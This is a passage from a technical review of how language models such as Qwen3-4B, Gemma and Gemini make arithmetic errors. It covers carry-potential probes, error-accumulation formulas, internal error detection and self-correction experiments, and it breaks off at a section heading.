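Wen and colleagues examined Qwen3-4B's final-layer vectors as it wrote the fifth digit of the answer, to find out whether the model represents the potential internally. They mapped these vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar vectors close together. The vectors formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. Within each cluster, they formed smaller groups according to the incoming carry.

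Vectors with the same last digit in their column sum formed a line through several clusters. If the column sum ends in 1, for example, the answer digit is 1 without a carry, 2 with a carry of 1 and 3 with a carry of 2, and the line passes through the clusters for these three digits in order. Correct answers lay mostly inside the clusters, while off-by-one errors lay mostly in the gaps between them. Vectors with a higher potential also lay further along the line, so those with a potential of 0.9 were closer to the next cluster than those with 0.1.

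A two-dimensional map can create patterns that aren't in the original vectors. Principal component analysis, a simpler method, showed the digit clusters but not the lines, and its two dimensions captured only 18% of the variation. But another mapping method showed the lines, and distances between the full 2,560-entry vectors followed the potential in the same way.

The exceptions were column sums ending in 8 or 9, where a carry can turn the answer digit from 9 to 0. Wen and colleagues found no continuous path between these two digits. In the digit circles that Levy and Geva found, 9 and 0 are neighbours. But those circles represent numbers in the operands, and the final layer may arrange digits differently. If 9 and 0 are far apart when the model chooses its output, it should confuse them less often than 4 and 5. The model's written answers would be enough to check this.

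Noise in the carry doesn't explain every error. When a probe could not recover the correct column sum from a vector, the vector usually wasn't on the path between two neighbouring digits. In these cases, the model seems to have added the column itself incorrectly.

The position of errors between clusters at the final layer is also unsurprising, because this layer's vectors directly determine each digit's score. If 4 and 5 have nearly equal scores, the vector will be somewhere between their clusters, whatever caused the uncertainty. The ordering by potential is better evidence because it connects the model's uncertainty to a specific quantity in the sum.

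### Pushing a vector along the line

Wen and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by moving vectors along one of these lines. They used column sums ending in 3, where a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They took the direction from the centre of the carry-1 group to the centre of the carry-2 group and added different multiples of it to the final-layer vector. The table shows how large a multiple was needed to change the digit in four examples.

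| Correct digit | Digit written | Carry potential | Push that changed the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | 0.5 towards 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.96 | 0.1 towards 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.3 towards 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | 0.5 towards 4 |

The two wrong digits, both close to the boundary, needed smaller pushes than the two correct ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that a continuous direction, similar to a carry, governs the model's decision. Four examples are weak support for this. At the final layer, moving from the cluster for 4 to the cluster for 5 would raise the score of 5 even if the direction had nothing to do with carries.

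Changing the carry at an earlier layer would be a stronger test, because the model would still have to use it to work out the digit. When Dalton tried to steer carries in Olmo, it had no more effect than steering in random directions, but that model was writing out its steps. The best positive result comes from a small transformer that Satariyan and colleagues trained only on multiplication. They swapped in vectors, just before the last layer, from problems with a different carry. The thousands digit changed by exactly the difference between the carries in 95 to 100% of cases, for every difference they tried.

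That model also shows why the final layer may be the wrong place to look for a carry. The ring of vectors ordered by carry was visible after the fourth layer, but after the sixth the vectors clustered by output digit instead. The ring is evidence that a network can represent carries on an ordered scale. These carries were whole numbers, though, so it doesn't show that the network also represents the fractional part of a potential.

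### Is the carry the weak point?

Wen and colleagues' main evidence that the carry is the weak point comes from the experiment described earlier, in which they calculated each digit from two probes and then replaced one probe's value with the true one. A breakdown of the results makes this evidence less convincing.

| Values used | Digits correct | Model's wrong digits corrected | Model's right digits kept |
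|---|---|---|---|
| Both from probes | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| True carry, column sum from probe | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True column sum, carry from probe | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

The true carry and the true column sum corrected almost the same share of the model's errors. Most of the accuracy gap comes from digits the model had already written correctly, which the carry probe made wrong about 5% of the time. The model must have had a good enough carry for nearly all of those digits, so this part of the gap reflects the probe's imprecision. The large share of off-by-one errors is better evidence that carries are the main problem.

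### What the noise might be

The noise level σ describes how widely the estimates seem to vary, but not why. Qwen3-4B always chose the token with the highest score, so its answers involved no deliberate randomness, and the "noise" must be an error that depends on the digits of the sum in some way no one has worked out. Besides diluted attention, Wen and colleagues suggest that the model packs many features into the same vector, which limits the precision of each. They have tested neither explanation.

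One way to investigate would be to compare sums with the same potential but different digits. If some combinations of digits reliably led to missed carries and others to extra ones, the errors would have a structure that a bell curve doesn't capture. A cruder procedure, such as adding the next two columns and guessing the effect of the rest, could also look like noise when averaged over thousands of sums.

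Using a single σ is also a simplification. Wen and colleagues fitted it to all columns together, but the first and last digits of the answer have different error curves. At the right-hand end, the potential can take only a few values, so a smooth curve describes it poorly. In the tens column of a two-operand sum, for example, the potential must be a multiple of 0.1 between 0 and 1.8. In 147 + 255, it is 1.2.

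### Multiplication errors look different

Long multiplication also involves carries, so a noisy estimate of the potential might cause errors there too. The October 2026 study *Close enough?* tested this in five small open models on 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit numbers to three-digit times four-digit numbers. The potential is defined as in addition, except that each column sums products of digits. In 99 × 99, the tens column is 81 + 81 = 162 and the units column is 81, so the potential at the hundreds is 16.2 + 0.81 = 17.01.

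The formula failed to predict Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on products of two-digit numbers. Even with the best-fitting noise level, 0.13, its R² was −1.74, so a flat line at the average error rate would have fitted better. Errors did not cluster around whole-number potentials, although problems without carries were still easier than problems with many carries.

One likely reason is that the model must compute many products before adding them. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) points out that each digit of the answer depends on every product of two digits in its own column or any column to its right. The thousands digit depends on ten such products when two four-digit numbers are multiplied, but on only four column sums when they are added. An error in any of the products can change the answer by almost any amount.

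The test was also hard for the formula because short products often have whole-number potentials. In 14 × 15, the units digits multiply to 20, so the potential at the tens is exactly 2 and the formula predicts an error rate of 50%. But 4 × 5 = 20 probably appears so often in the training data that a model doesn't need to estimate the carry.

The errors are stronger evidence against a noisy carry. Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7% of them had the same parity as the correct digit (both even or both odd). By chance, this would happen about 44% of the time, since four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. A carry that is off by one always changes the digit's parity, so it can account for at most 7.3% of these errors.

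| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The pattern is strong in one model, weaker in two related ones and absent in the other two. *Close enough?* suggests that Llama and Gemma may simply have been too inaccurate to show it. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of its products of two three-digit numbers right, yet 91% of the wrong hundreds digits in those products had the right parity.

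A model could get a digit's parity right but the digit itself wrong if it represents numbers partly as waves of different periods. Zhou and colleagues found such waves in GPT-2-XL, where one late layer favoured all even answers. A wave of period 2 would preserve the parity even when the other waves were too imprecise to identify the digit. The parity of the tens digit also depends on the carry from the units, so Qwen3.5-2B must usually have computed at least whether that carry was odd or even. No one has yet tested this explanation by probing or patching the model.

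In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, Qwen3.5-2B's errors look more like those in addition. Of the wrong digits there, 64% and 85% respectively were off by one, as we would expect from a noisy carry. The evidence for these columns is weaker because only the larger problems have answers long enough to reach them.

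## How small errors build up over a long answer

If a model gets each digit right 99% of the time, and each digit is a separate chance of error, it gets a whole 100-digit answer right only 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. With an accuracy of p per step, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

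H = ln(s) / ln(p)

By this calculation, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy per digit therefore lets a model add much longer numbers.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used similar reasoning to argue that transformers will fail on large enough multi-step problems. Its proof assumes that errors in individual steps are independent and that a wrong step almost always makes the final answer wrong. But measured accuracy usually stays near 100% for short problems and then falls faster than it would if errors were independent. Raju and Netrapalli try to explain this pattern in *A model of errors in transformers*.

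### Noise from irrelevant digits

At each step of column addition, a model needs only two digits and a carry. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that attention also gives some weight to the other digits in the context, and that each of these digits adds a small error to the vector from which the model predicts its next token. A longer problem has more irrelevant digits, so the total error grows. If the total stays below a threshold, the model still picks the right token and the error disappears. Above the threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

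Their derivation makes four assumptions:

1. On a given task, the language model behaves like a small transformer whose weights differ slightly from those of an ideal one that never makes mistakes.
2. It writes a wrong token exactly when its final vector is further than τ from the ideal one.
3. The largest such error during an answer has q components, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance v.
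4. The variance grows with the length of the problem, c, as v = σ²c^(2α).

The accuracy a is then the probability that the largest error stays below the threshold. With r = qσ²/τ² and α = 1, this is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity.

The quantity rc² is the average squared error as a fraction of the squared threshold. It reaches 1 when the length c is 1/√r, where accuracy is between 50% and 68% if q is at least 1. So r roughly determines the length at which accuracy collapses, and q determines how sharply it does. Raju and Netrapalli interpret r as a noise rate per token and q as the number of directions an error can take, or roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.

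### What they argue and what they fit

The main support for the first assumption is that the resulting formula fits. The second simplifies how a model chooses its output, and the third uses a normal distribution because it is the simplest choice.

Raju and Netrapalli do argue for the fourth assumption. If the contributions from irrelevant digits point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the variance grows in proportion to c (α = ½). If they point the same way, it grows in proportion to c² (α = 1). They could point the same way because the context repeats the same ten digits, and a model that makes poor use of position would treat the repeats alike.

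The error can grow in proportion to length only while the wrong digits' share of attention is small, because attention weights always add up to 1. In the earlier example of attention spread over longer operands, ten times as many digits raised that share only about sevenfold.

The data don't determine α either. On average across all tasks and models, α = ½ and α = 1 fit equally well, and the best-fitting value is 0.74. Raju and Netrapalli chose 1 because it gives smaller values of q, which are easier to interpret. They then fitted r and q separately for each combination of task and model.

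### An example with two error directions

With q = 2, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table compares the result for r = 0.0001 with independent errors at a constant rate, chosen so that both curves agree at 100 digits.

| Length | Accumulated noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

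With accumulated noise, accuracy stays high for longer than with independent errors, then drops more steeply. At great lengths, the curve flattens into a power law, c^(−q), so doubling the length divides accuracy by 4 in this example. (The paper's main text gives an exponent of 2q, but the formula and the paper's appendix give q.) With independent errors, accuracy falls exponentially, so it is lower than with accumulated noise beyond about 1,000 digits.

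The slow tail comes from the third assumption, because a normal distribution centred on zero always leaves some chance of a tiny error, however large the typical error is. That is a strange property for the largest error in a very long answer, and it is hard to test because accuracy at those lengths is close to zero.

### Tests on addition and multiplication

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts and usually 200 problems at each length. All three models reasoned in text before answering, so these results don't describe a single pass through the layers.

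Four of the eight tasks were decimal addition, decimal addition by a prescribed procedure, binary addition, and multiplication of 7869 by numbers of increasing length. The others were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear transformations, choosing non-adjacent list entries with the largest sum, and listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. For the last two, the prompt contained the full algorithm, but the models' accuracy still collapsed as the problems grew.

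The table shows the length at which each model would get half the answers right, calculated from the fitted values of r and q.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal addition | 20 digits | 19 digits | formula fails |
| Decimal addition, prescribed procedure | 27 digits | 36 digits | 46 digits |
| Binary addition | 12 digits | 16 digits | 15 digits |
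| Multiplication by 7869 | 8 digits | 8 digits | 12 digits |

The formula fitted well in almost every case, although it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists. The exception was ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods at different lengths, which would violate their first assumption.

To check this, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split both numbers into digits, reverse them, add them in pairs, carry from left to right along the reversed list, and reverse the result. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula. That supports their explanation, but the new prompt also changed how much the model wrote and how it lined up the digits. Because this procedure starts with the units, the model doesn't need to look ahead for carries, yet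 all three models still failed on long numbers.

The fitted values of q are hard to explain if q counts competing tokens. A binary digit has only one wrong alternative, so q should be smaller in binary addition than in decimal addition. But it was larger for both Flash (9.5 in binary, 1.5 in decimal) and DeepSeek (5.2 in binary, 2.3 in decimal). For Pro, q was 0.56 in addition by the prescribed procedure, which would mean about half a competing token. The models may have been choosing between other tokens while they reasoned, but it seems safer to treat q as a measure of the curve's steepness.

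### A prompt that labels each digit

If attention to irrelevant digits causes the errors, labels that help a model find the right digits should reduce them. Raju and Netrapalli tested this on multiplication by asking Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, with the digit in the 10^k place as the coefficient of x^k. The model multiplied the polynomials, worked out the carries and turned the result back into a number.

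The fitted value of r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. By the same calculation as in the table, the length at which Flash gets half the answers right rose from about 8 digits to 17, which is longer than Pro's length with the ordinary prompt.

The labels may not explain all of the improvement. The instructions in the ordinary prompt were to list the partial products and then add them, while those in the polynomial prompt were to write every coefficient on its own line, handle the carries separately from the multiplication, and check the conversions carefully. Running the same steps without the powers of x would show how much the labels contribute.

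### Does the error rate rise with length?

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested the shape of the accuracy curve more thoroughly. They had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, do up to three kinds of repetitive task without tools: shifting letters along an alphabet, adding integers, and multiplying strings of operators from quantum mechanics. A constant, independent error rate fitted the results badly in all 19 combinations of model and task.

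Four other formulas, each with two parameters, fitted much better. Their estimates of where accuracy reaches 50% were usually within 6% of each other. Raju and Netrapalli's formula was not among them, but the result still weakens the case for any particular mechanism, because several quite different equations can describe the same drop.

Accuracy was 50% at 73 digits for Grok-4, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 244 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 344 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure for Flash is about four times the figure calculated from Raju and Netrapalli's fit. The two studies used different prompts, and Hou and colleagues put ten problems in each prompt, so these figures apply to a model in a particular test setup.

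Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps influence each other, but this doesn't follow from the curves alone. A model could make independent errors within each sum and still have a higher error rate on longer sums. In the example with two error directions, error rates of 0.04% per digit at 50 digits, 0.46% at 100 and 0.75% at 200 would give the same accuracies.

This may also reconcile these results with those of Bie and colleagues, who found that close carries fail roughly independently. Their formula counts close carries, while Raju and Netrapalli's counts digits, but if each close carry failed at a constant rate, accuracy would still fall exponentially with length. Bie and colleagues tested only sums with the same number of close carries, so that rate could rise in longer sums. They also asked for only the answer, while Raju and Netrapalli's models reasoned at length.

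Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by keeping the numbers the same length and varying the number of close carries. Accuracy should fall as close carries become more common if they are the main source of error, but hardly change if only accumulated noise matters.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model may also do worse because its own earlier mistakes remain in its input. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total over many turns, looking up one number to add in each turn. When they inserted wrong totals into the earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. But even when all the earlier totals were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Recent models that reason before answering were not affected by the earlier mistakes.

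When a model writes a sum directly, the first incorrect digit makes the whole answer wrong, and further errors don't change the score. The steep fall in whole-answer accuracy can therefore be explained only by a decline in accuracy that occurs even when all earlier digits are correct. Earlier mistakes in the context could matter more when a model reasons in text, where it may correct a mistake or carry it into the answer, or when it solves ten problems in one reply.

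### Where the noise would come from

Raju and Netrapalli inferred noise in attention from the shape of accuracy curves, without examining the internals of any of the models. Their formula predicts only whether a whole answer is right, so it does not distinguish a missed carry from a shifted operand or a miscopied digit.

The conference slides for *A model of errors in transformers* include an example in which a model was asked for 9627541239 + 2928938366 and answered 12556479065. The correct sum is 12556479605, so the model had swapped the tens and hundreds digits. This error is neither a close carry nor a misalignment. The model may have attended to the wrong place while copying a finished result, but the answer alone can't show this.

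Results on list reversal suggest that copying errors explain only part of the failures. The fitted curve predicts that Flash should reverse a list of 40 digits correctly about 95% of the time, though the true rate may be slightly lower because the curve fits short lists less well. Adding two 20-digit numbers also involves 40 input digits, but Flash gets only about half of these sums right. The comparison is rough because the reversal prompt asked for each entry on a numbered line, which may have helped the model keep track of its position.

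Wen and colleagues probed Qwen3-4B's vectors and traced most of its errors to the carry, not the column sum. Researchers could do similar work on DeepSeek R1, whose weights are public. They could compare right and wrong sums of the same length and measure the share of attention that goes to irrelevant digits just before the first mistake, both in the reasoning and in the final answer. If accumulated attention noise causes the errors, that share should be higher in the sums the model gets wrong.

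## Signals inside the model that an answer is wrong

When a model writes a wrong digit, its internal vectors might contain a trace of the mistake, or even the correct digit, although nothing in the text marks the error. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for both in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that writes one digit per token.

The model added pairs of three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000 and got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, or about 1%. All but one of the wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit, so the researchers probed only for that digit, using the vector at the equals sign. They picked 800 sums, about half of which the model had got wrong, and used 70% to train the probes and the rest to test them.

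### Four ways to read a digit

They compared four kinds of probe at each of the model's 26 layers. Here x is the model's vector, and training sets the weights w and b.

- The linear probe computes w·x + b and rounds the result to a whole number, so it works only if the digits lie in order along a line.
- The circular probe projects x onto two learned directions, which gives a point on a plane, and converts the angle θ of that point into the digit 10θ/2π. It suits the digit circles that Levy and Geva found.
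- The logistic probe has a separate weight vector for each digit and picks the digit with the highest score, w_i·x.
- The MLP probe puts a layer of 512 artificial neurons between the vector and the ten scores, so it can combine the entries of x in more complicated ways.

The linear probe failed at every layer. The other three improved towards the end of the network, where they predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy and the correct digit with more than 90%. A probe that repeated the model's digit would be right in only about half of these sums. To reach 90% overall, a probe must have predicted the correct digit in roughly 80% or more of the sums the model got wrong.

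Two such probes can be combined into an error detector that flags a sum whenever their readings disagree. Sun and colleagues also trained an MLP to predict directly whether the model's digit was right. Most of these detectors were more than 90% accurate in the late layers, and some were close to 95%. Results were similar for subtraction, for numbers of up to five digits, and for Microsoft's Phi-3.

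### Does the probe do the sum itself?

A probe trained to predict correct answers might have learned to add the operands itself. Sun and colleagues tested this by training MLP probes to read the operands at layer 5, where they identified individual digits with 88 to 100% accuracy. A probe that could add should therefore have predicted the correct answer at layer 5 too, but probes could do so only much later in the network.

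This is good evidence that the probe doesn't do the whole calculation itself, though it may still do part of it. The probe had only 560 sums to learn from, which is very few for learning three-digit addition from scratch. But in the late layers, the model has already done most of the calculation, so the probe may have little left to do. The researchers find it more plausible that their probes refine partial, noisy information about the correct answer than that the vector contains a clean copy of it.

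A detector could also score well using only the numbers being added, because Sun and colleagues balanced their sample by digit and by correctness but not by carry pattern. In the larger Gemma models that Baeumel and colleagues tested, errors in the first digit occurred almost only when the tens digits added to 9. If the same is true of Gemma 2 2B, a rule that flagged every such sum would catch nearly all the errors and wrongly flag about a tenth of the correct answers. It would score about 95% on a balanced sample, as good as the best detectors, without using any information about what the model is going to write.

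The detectors did little better than chance in the early layers, so they evidently couldn't learn this rule from the operands. But later layers might contain the tens sum, or some signal that a carry is uncertain. Comparing right and wrong answers to sums with the same carry pattern would show whether the detectors respond to errors or just to difficult sums.

Balanced samples also make detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. Gemma 2 2B makes about 104 errors in 10,000 sums. A detector that was 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would catch 99 of them, but it would also flag about 495 correct answers, so only one in six flagged answers would be wrong.

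### From bare sums to written steps

Sun and colleagues then tested the detectors on word problems whose solutions require only addition. They replaced the original numbers with random three-digit ones and had the model write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums were up to 85% accurate on these steps, about as accurate as detectors trained on the steps themselves. When the model wrote its reasoning freely, the best detector, trained on bare sums of up to five digits, was 72% accurate. The signal therefore doesn't depend entirely on one prompt format, although it could still reflect difficulty.

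The detectors were less useful for correcting the errors. One detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. After each flagged step, the researchers added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. With the best wording, the model corrected 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. The sample was balanced, which suggests that about half of the 685 steps were wrong. If so, the method corrected only about 6% of all errors.

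### Why there is no sharp error flag

Wen and colleagues trained similar probes on Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They used logistic probes on the final layer, at the fifth digit of the answer.

| What the probe had to read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model wrote | 98.81% |
| Correct digit | 94.85% |
| Whether the written digit was correct | 82.41% |

The probe for correctness did worst, even though one could work out correctness by comparing the other two readings. The makeup of its sample may explain this. Each probe's sample was balanced for its own target, so the sample for correctness contained far more errors than an ordinary set of sums, and the correct digit is hardest to read when the model makes an error.

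The noisy-carry account also implies that a probe reading the model's estimate of the carry potential can detect that a carry is doubtful, but not that it is wrong. Suppose the estimate is 1.01, so the model carries 1. The answer is right if the true potential is 1.03 and wrong if it is 0.98, but the estimate is the same in both cases.

With noise of 0.05 and evenly spread potentials, the carry is wrong 42% of the time when the estimate is 1.01, 16% when it is 1.05, and 2% when it is 1.10. The risk declines smoothly, so no cutoff separates right answers from wrong ones. Under these assumptions, even a detector that read the estimate perfectly would be only about 91% accurate on a balanced sample.

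A logistic probe is also limited because it divides the vectors with a single flat boundary, while doubtful vectors lie in the gaps between many pairs of neighbouring digits. The MLP detectors for Gemma 2 2B could fit a more complicated boundary, and they were used on much shorter sums. The difference between 82% and 95% therefore doesn't show that Qwen3-4B has less information about its errors.

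### Correcting digits with a consistency check

Wen and colleagues also used probes to correct the model as it wrote. One MLP probe reads the last digit of the column sum, r, and another estimates the carry potential, Φ. The method accepts the model's digit if it equals

(r + c) mod 10

for some carry c that is the whole part of a number between Φ − δ and Φ + δ, where δ is a tolerance. Otherwise, it replaces the digit with (r + floor(Φ)) mod 10.

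For example, the hundreds digits of 147 + 293 add to 3 and the potential is 1.40. With δ = 0.1, the only plausible carry is 1, so the check would change a 3 to a 4. In 147 + 255, the potential is 1.02, which makes carries of 0 and 1 both plausible. The check would then accept either 3 or 4, although only 4 is correct. By design, it doesn't correct the closest cases, where the model is most likely to make mistakes.

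Setting δ to zero removes this leniency, so every digit comes from the two probes, as in the experiment that compared column sums and carries. The check then corrected more of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits but also made more of its correct digits wrong, and the share of fully correct answers fell from 28.1% to 23.2%. With δ = 0.1, the check corrected 30% of the wrong digits and kept 98% of the correct ones. Accuracy per digit rose from 86.26% to 89.56%, and 32.4% of answers were fully correct.

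The table compares this check with two other methods. The first replaces the model's digits with the readings of an MLP probe trained on correct digits. The second, based on the method of Sun and colleagues, prompts the model again when such a probe's reading differs from the model's output. Qwen3-8B added twelve-digit numbers, and the other two models added ten-digit numbers.

| Whole answers correct | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3-8B |
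|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.1% | 31.7% | 56.3% |
| Consistency check, δ = 0.1 | 32.4% | 35.8% | 57.1% |
| Replacement by probe | 30.0% | 37.8% | 64.4% |
| Prompting again | 26.1% | 32.1% | 53.6% |

At the fifth digit, the consistency check corrected only 108 of Qwen3-4B's 705 errors. Wen and colleagues take the check's success as confirmation that the model keeps the correct components even when its output is wrong, but the improvement is too small to support this for most errors. Direct replacement did better than the check on the other two models, so splitting the digit into a column sum and a carry has no consistent advantage over reading it in one step.

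Prompting again corrected just 0.08% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits, and accuracy per digit fell to 79.90%. That drop is hard to reconcile with the reported finding that 99.98% of correct digits stayed the same, unless the added text disturbed digits later in the answer. Wen and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the model repeats its mistake because attention can still use vectors from the first attempt, and that a mild remark isn't enough to correct an error the model is confident about. The task was also harder than in the word problems, because the model had to resume in the middle of a number instead of redoing a whole sum.

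### Why models don't notice wrong results

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small language models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, check a result themselves. The models read a short word problem with a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and had to judge whether the solution was valid.

The models could often detect the error when the solution gave 16 in one place and 13 in the other, but they mostly missed it when the solution gave 16 in both. Qwen2.5 1.5B handled only 12.4% of the cases with matching numbers correctly, although all four models got every sum right when they had to complete the equation themselves.

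The explanation lies in a few attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which the researchers call consistency heads. These heads respond when the digits of the stated result match those of the final answer, whether or not the sum is correct. The researchers took the activations of six such heads from a solution with only one wrong number and inserted them while the model read a solution with the same wrong number twice. The model then detected the error much more often. As a control, they did the same with six other heads chosen at random.

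The model computes the correct sum, but too late for this comparison. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a linear probe could read the correct result only in the higher layers. Attention heads in a middle layer read the previous layer's output at other positions, so these heads can't use a result that first appears higher in the network. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the vector from layer 22 and added it to layer 1 at the next digit, the model's accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

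These experiments used only sums of two single digits. The researchers also traced the checking process on prompts that the models judged correctly, which can miss what causes the mistakes. For example, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that partial networks that reproduced at least 97% of GPT-2 small's correct choices in a sentence-completion task reproduced at most 42% of its errors.

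No one seems to have looked for consistency heads in long sums. The same timing problem could well occur there, because the correct digit becomes readable in Qwen3-4B only at layer 24 of 36. A long sum answered directly also has no second copy of the result to compare.

### Training and scale

Training a model to notice its mistakes is hard. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on worked multiplications of four-digit numbers. A fifth of the examples contained planted errors, each followed by a statement that it was a mistake and then by the correct step. Half of the errors planted in addition steps were close carry errors.

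The models learned to detect planted errors but did much worse on natural errors, which the researchers took from versions trained without planted errors. Gemma 3 1B detected 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B detected 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the planted ones. The models often flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again.

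Unfamiliar errors can't be the whole reason, because the planted errors included exact copies of at least 95% of a sample of natural ones. But planted errors are placed at random, while natural errors occur in sums that are hard for the model, which it is likely to get wrong again. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may have one circuit for computing a step and another for checking it, but be unable to use the check to change the computation.

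Larger models are much better at noticing errors in text. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to school word problems, each containing one wrong equation. Accuracy was 58 percentage points lower than with correct partial solutions for Ministral 3B and 56 points lower for Gemma 3 4B, but only 7 points lower for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Qwen3 235B. It did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. Many of the wrong results were far off, such as 40 − 7 = 89, so the test gives little evidence of whether these models would notice a single missed carry in a long number. It also doesn't show whether they check internally or redo the calculation in writing.

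Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, also found that errors on factual questions are easier to detect than to correct. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers, and it endorsed 68% of the wrong ones. A probe on the vector just after an answer could predict very well which wrong answers the model would reject. It was only slightly better than guessing at predicting which of the answers the model changed would end up correct, scoring 0.614, where 0.5 is chance. Arithmetic may differ, because a model can recalculate a sum but can't work out a fact it never learned.

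### Knowledge or partial evidence

In the replacement test by Wen and colleagues, a probe trained to read correct digits corrected only 32% of the wrong digits in Qwen3-4B, 34% in Gemma 3 4B and 42% in Qwen3-8B. If the models had usually computed the correct digit and then written a different one, the probe should have corrected most of the errors.

The much better result for Gemma 2 2B is less decisive than it looks. About half of the answers in that sample were wrong, so a doubtful carry strongly suggested that the model's digit was wrong. If the model's errors also tended to go in one direction, a probe could find the correct digit by reading the digit the model wrote and adding or subtracting 1.

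A probe can also be more accurate than the model when both use exactly the same information. For example, if a model carries whenever its estimate of the potential passes 0.95 instead of 1, a probe trained on correct answers would learn to use 1. It would then output correct digits that no part of the network had computed. The opposite biases of Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on long carry chains may come from wrong thresholds like this one.

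A stricter test would train the probe only on sums the model got right, where the written and correct digits are the same, and then apply it to wrong answers. If the probe output the correct digit for those answers, the model would be representing that digit in its usual form. If it output the written digit, the success of earlier probes would depend on having errors in their training data. No one seems to have published this test for arithmetic.

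Current evidence suggests that when a model gets a digit wrong, its activations contain only partial information about the correct digit, rather than the correct digit itself. A trained probe can often use an accurate column sum and an imprecise carry to detect that the model's digit is doubtful, and can sometimes use them to predict the correct one.

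## Do models lack an addition algorithm or run one unreliably?

An addition algorithm applies the same steps to every column, whatever the digits and however long the number. Language models make mistakes when they add, and researchers disagree about why. Some think that models never learned a general procedure, while others think that they learned something close to one but execute it badly. De Leeuw et al. (2025) point out in *Semantic Deception* that studies of whether models generalize or memorize when they add have found support for both.

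### What each account predicts

On the partial-rules account, a model has many rules that each cover some sums, rather than a general procedure, and the answer comes from their overlap. On the limited-reach account, the model treats all columns alike but uses only some of the relevant digits, as in the one-digit lookahead heuristic of Baeumel and colleagues. On the noise account, the model uses all the relevant digits but computes something imprecisely. This could be the carry, as Wen and colleagues propose, or the information that attention collects from a long context.

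| | Partial rules | Limited reach | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer numbers | Uneven accuracy, with sharp drops at lengths that are rare in training | Errors only where a carry depends on columns out of reach | Errors mostly where a small slip changes a digit |
| Unfamiliar symbols for the digits | Failure, because the rules depend on familiar tokens | The usual errors, if the model can read the symbols | The usual errors, if the model can read the symbols |
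| Repeated attempts | The same sums keep failing | New guesses on the same undecided carries | Close cases change, clear cases don't |
| Further training | Gains mostly on sums like those in training | Longer reach, if the training sums need it | Fewer errors everywhere |

Giving a model the same problem repeatedly is informative only if it picks its tokens with some randomness. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token should give the same wrong answer every time, even if an imprecise carry caused the error. With random sampling, the answer changes often when two digits have nearly equal scores.

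### A bag of heuristics

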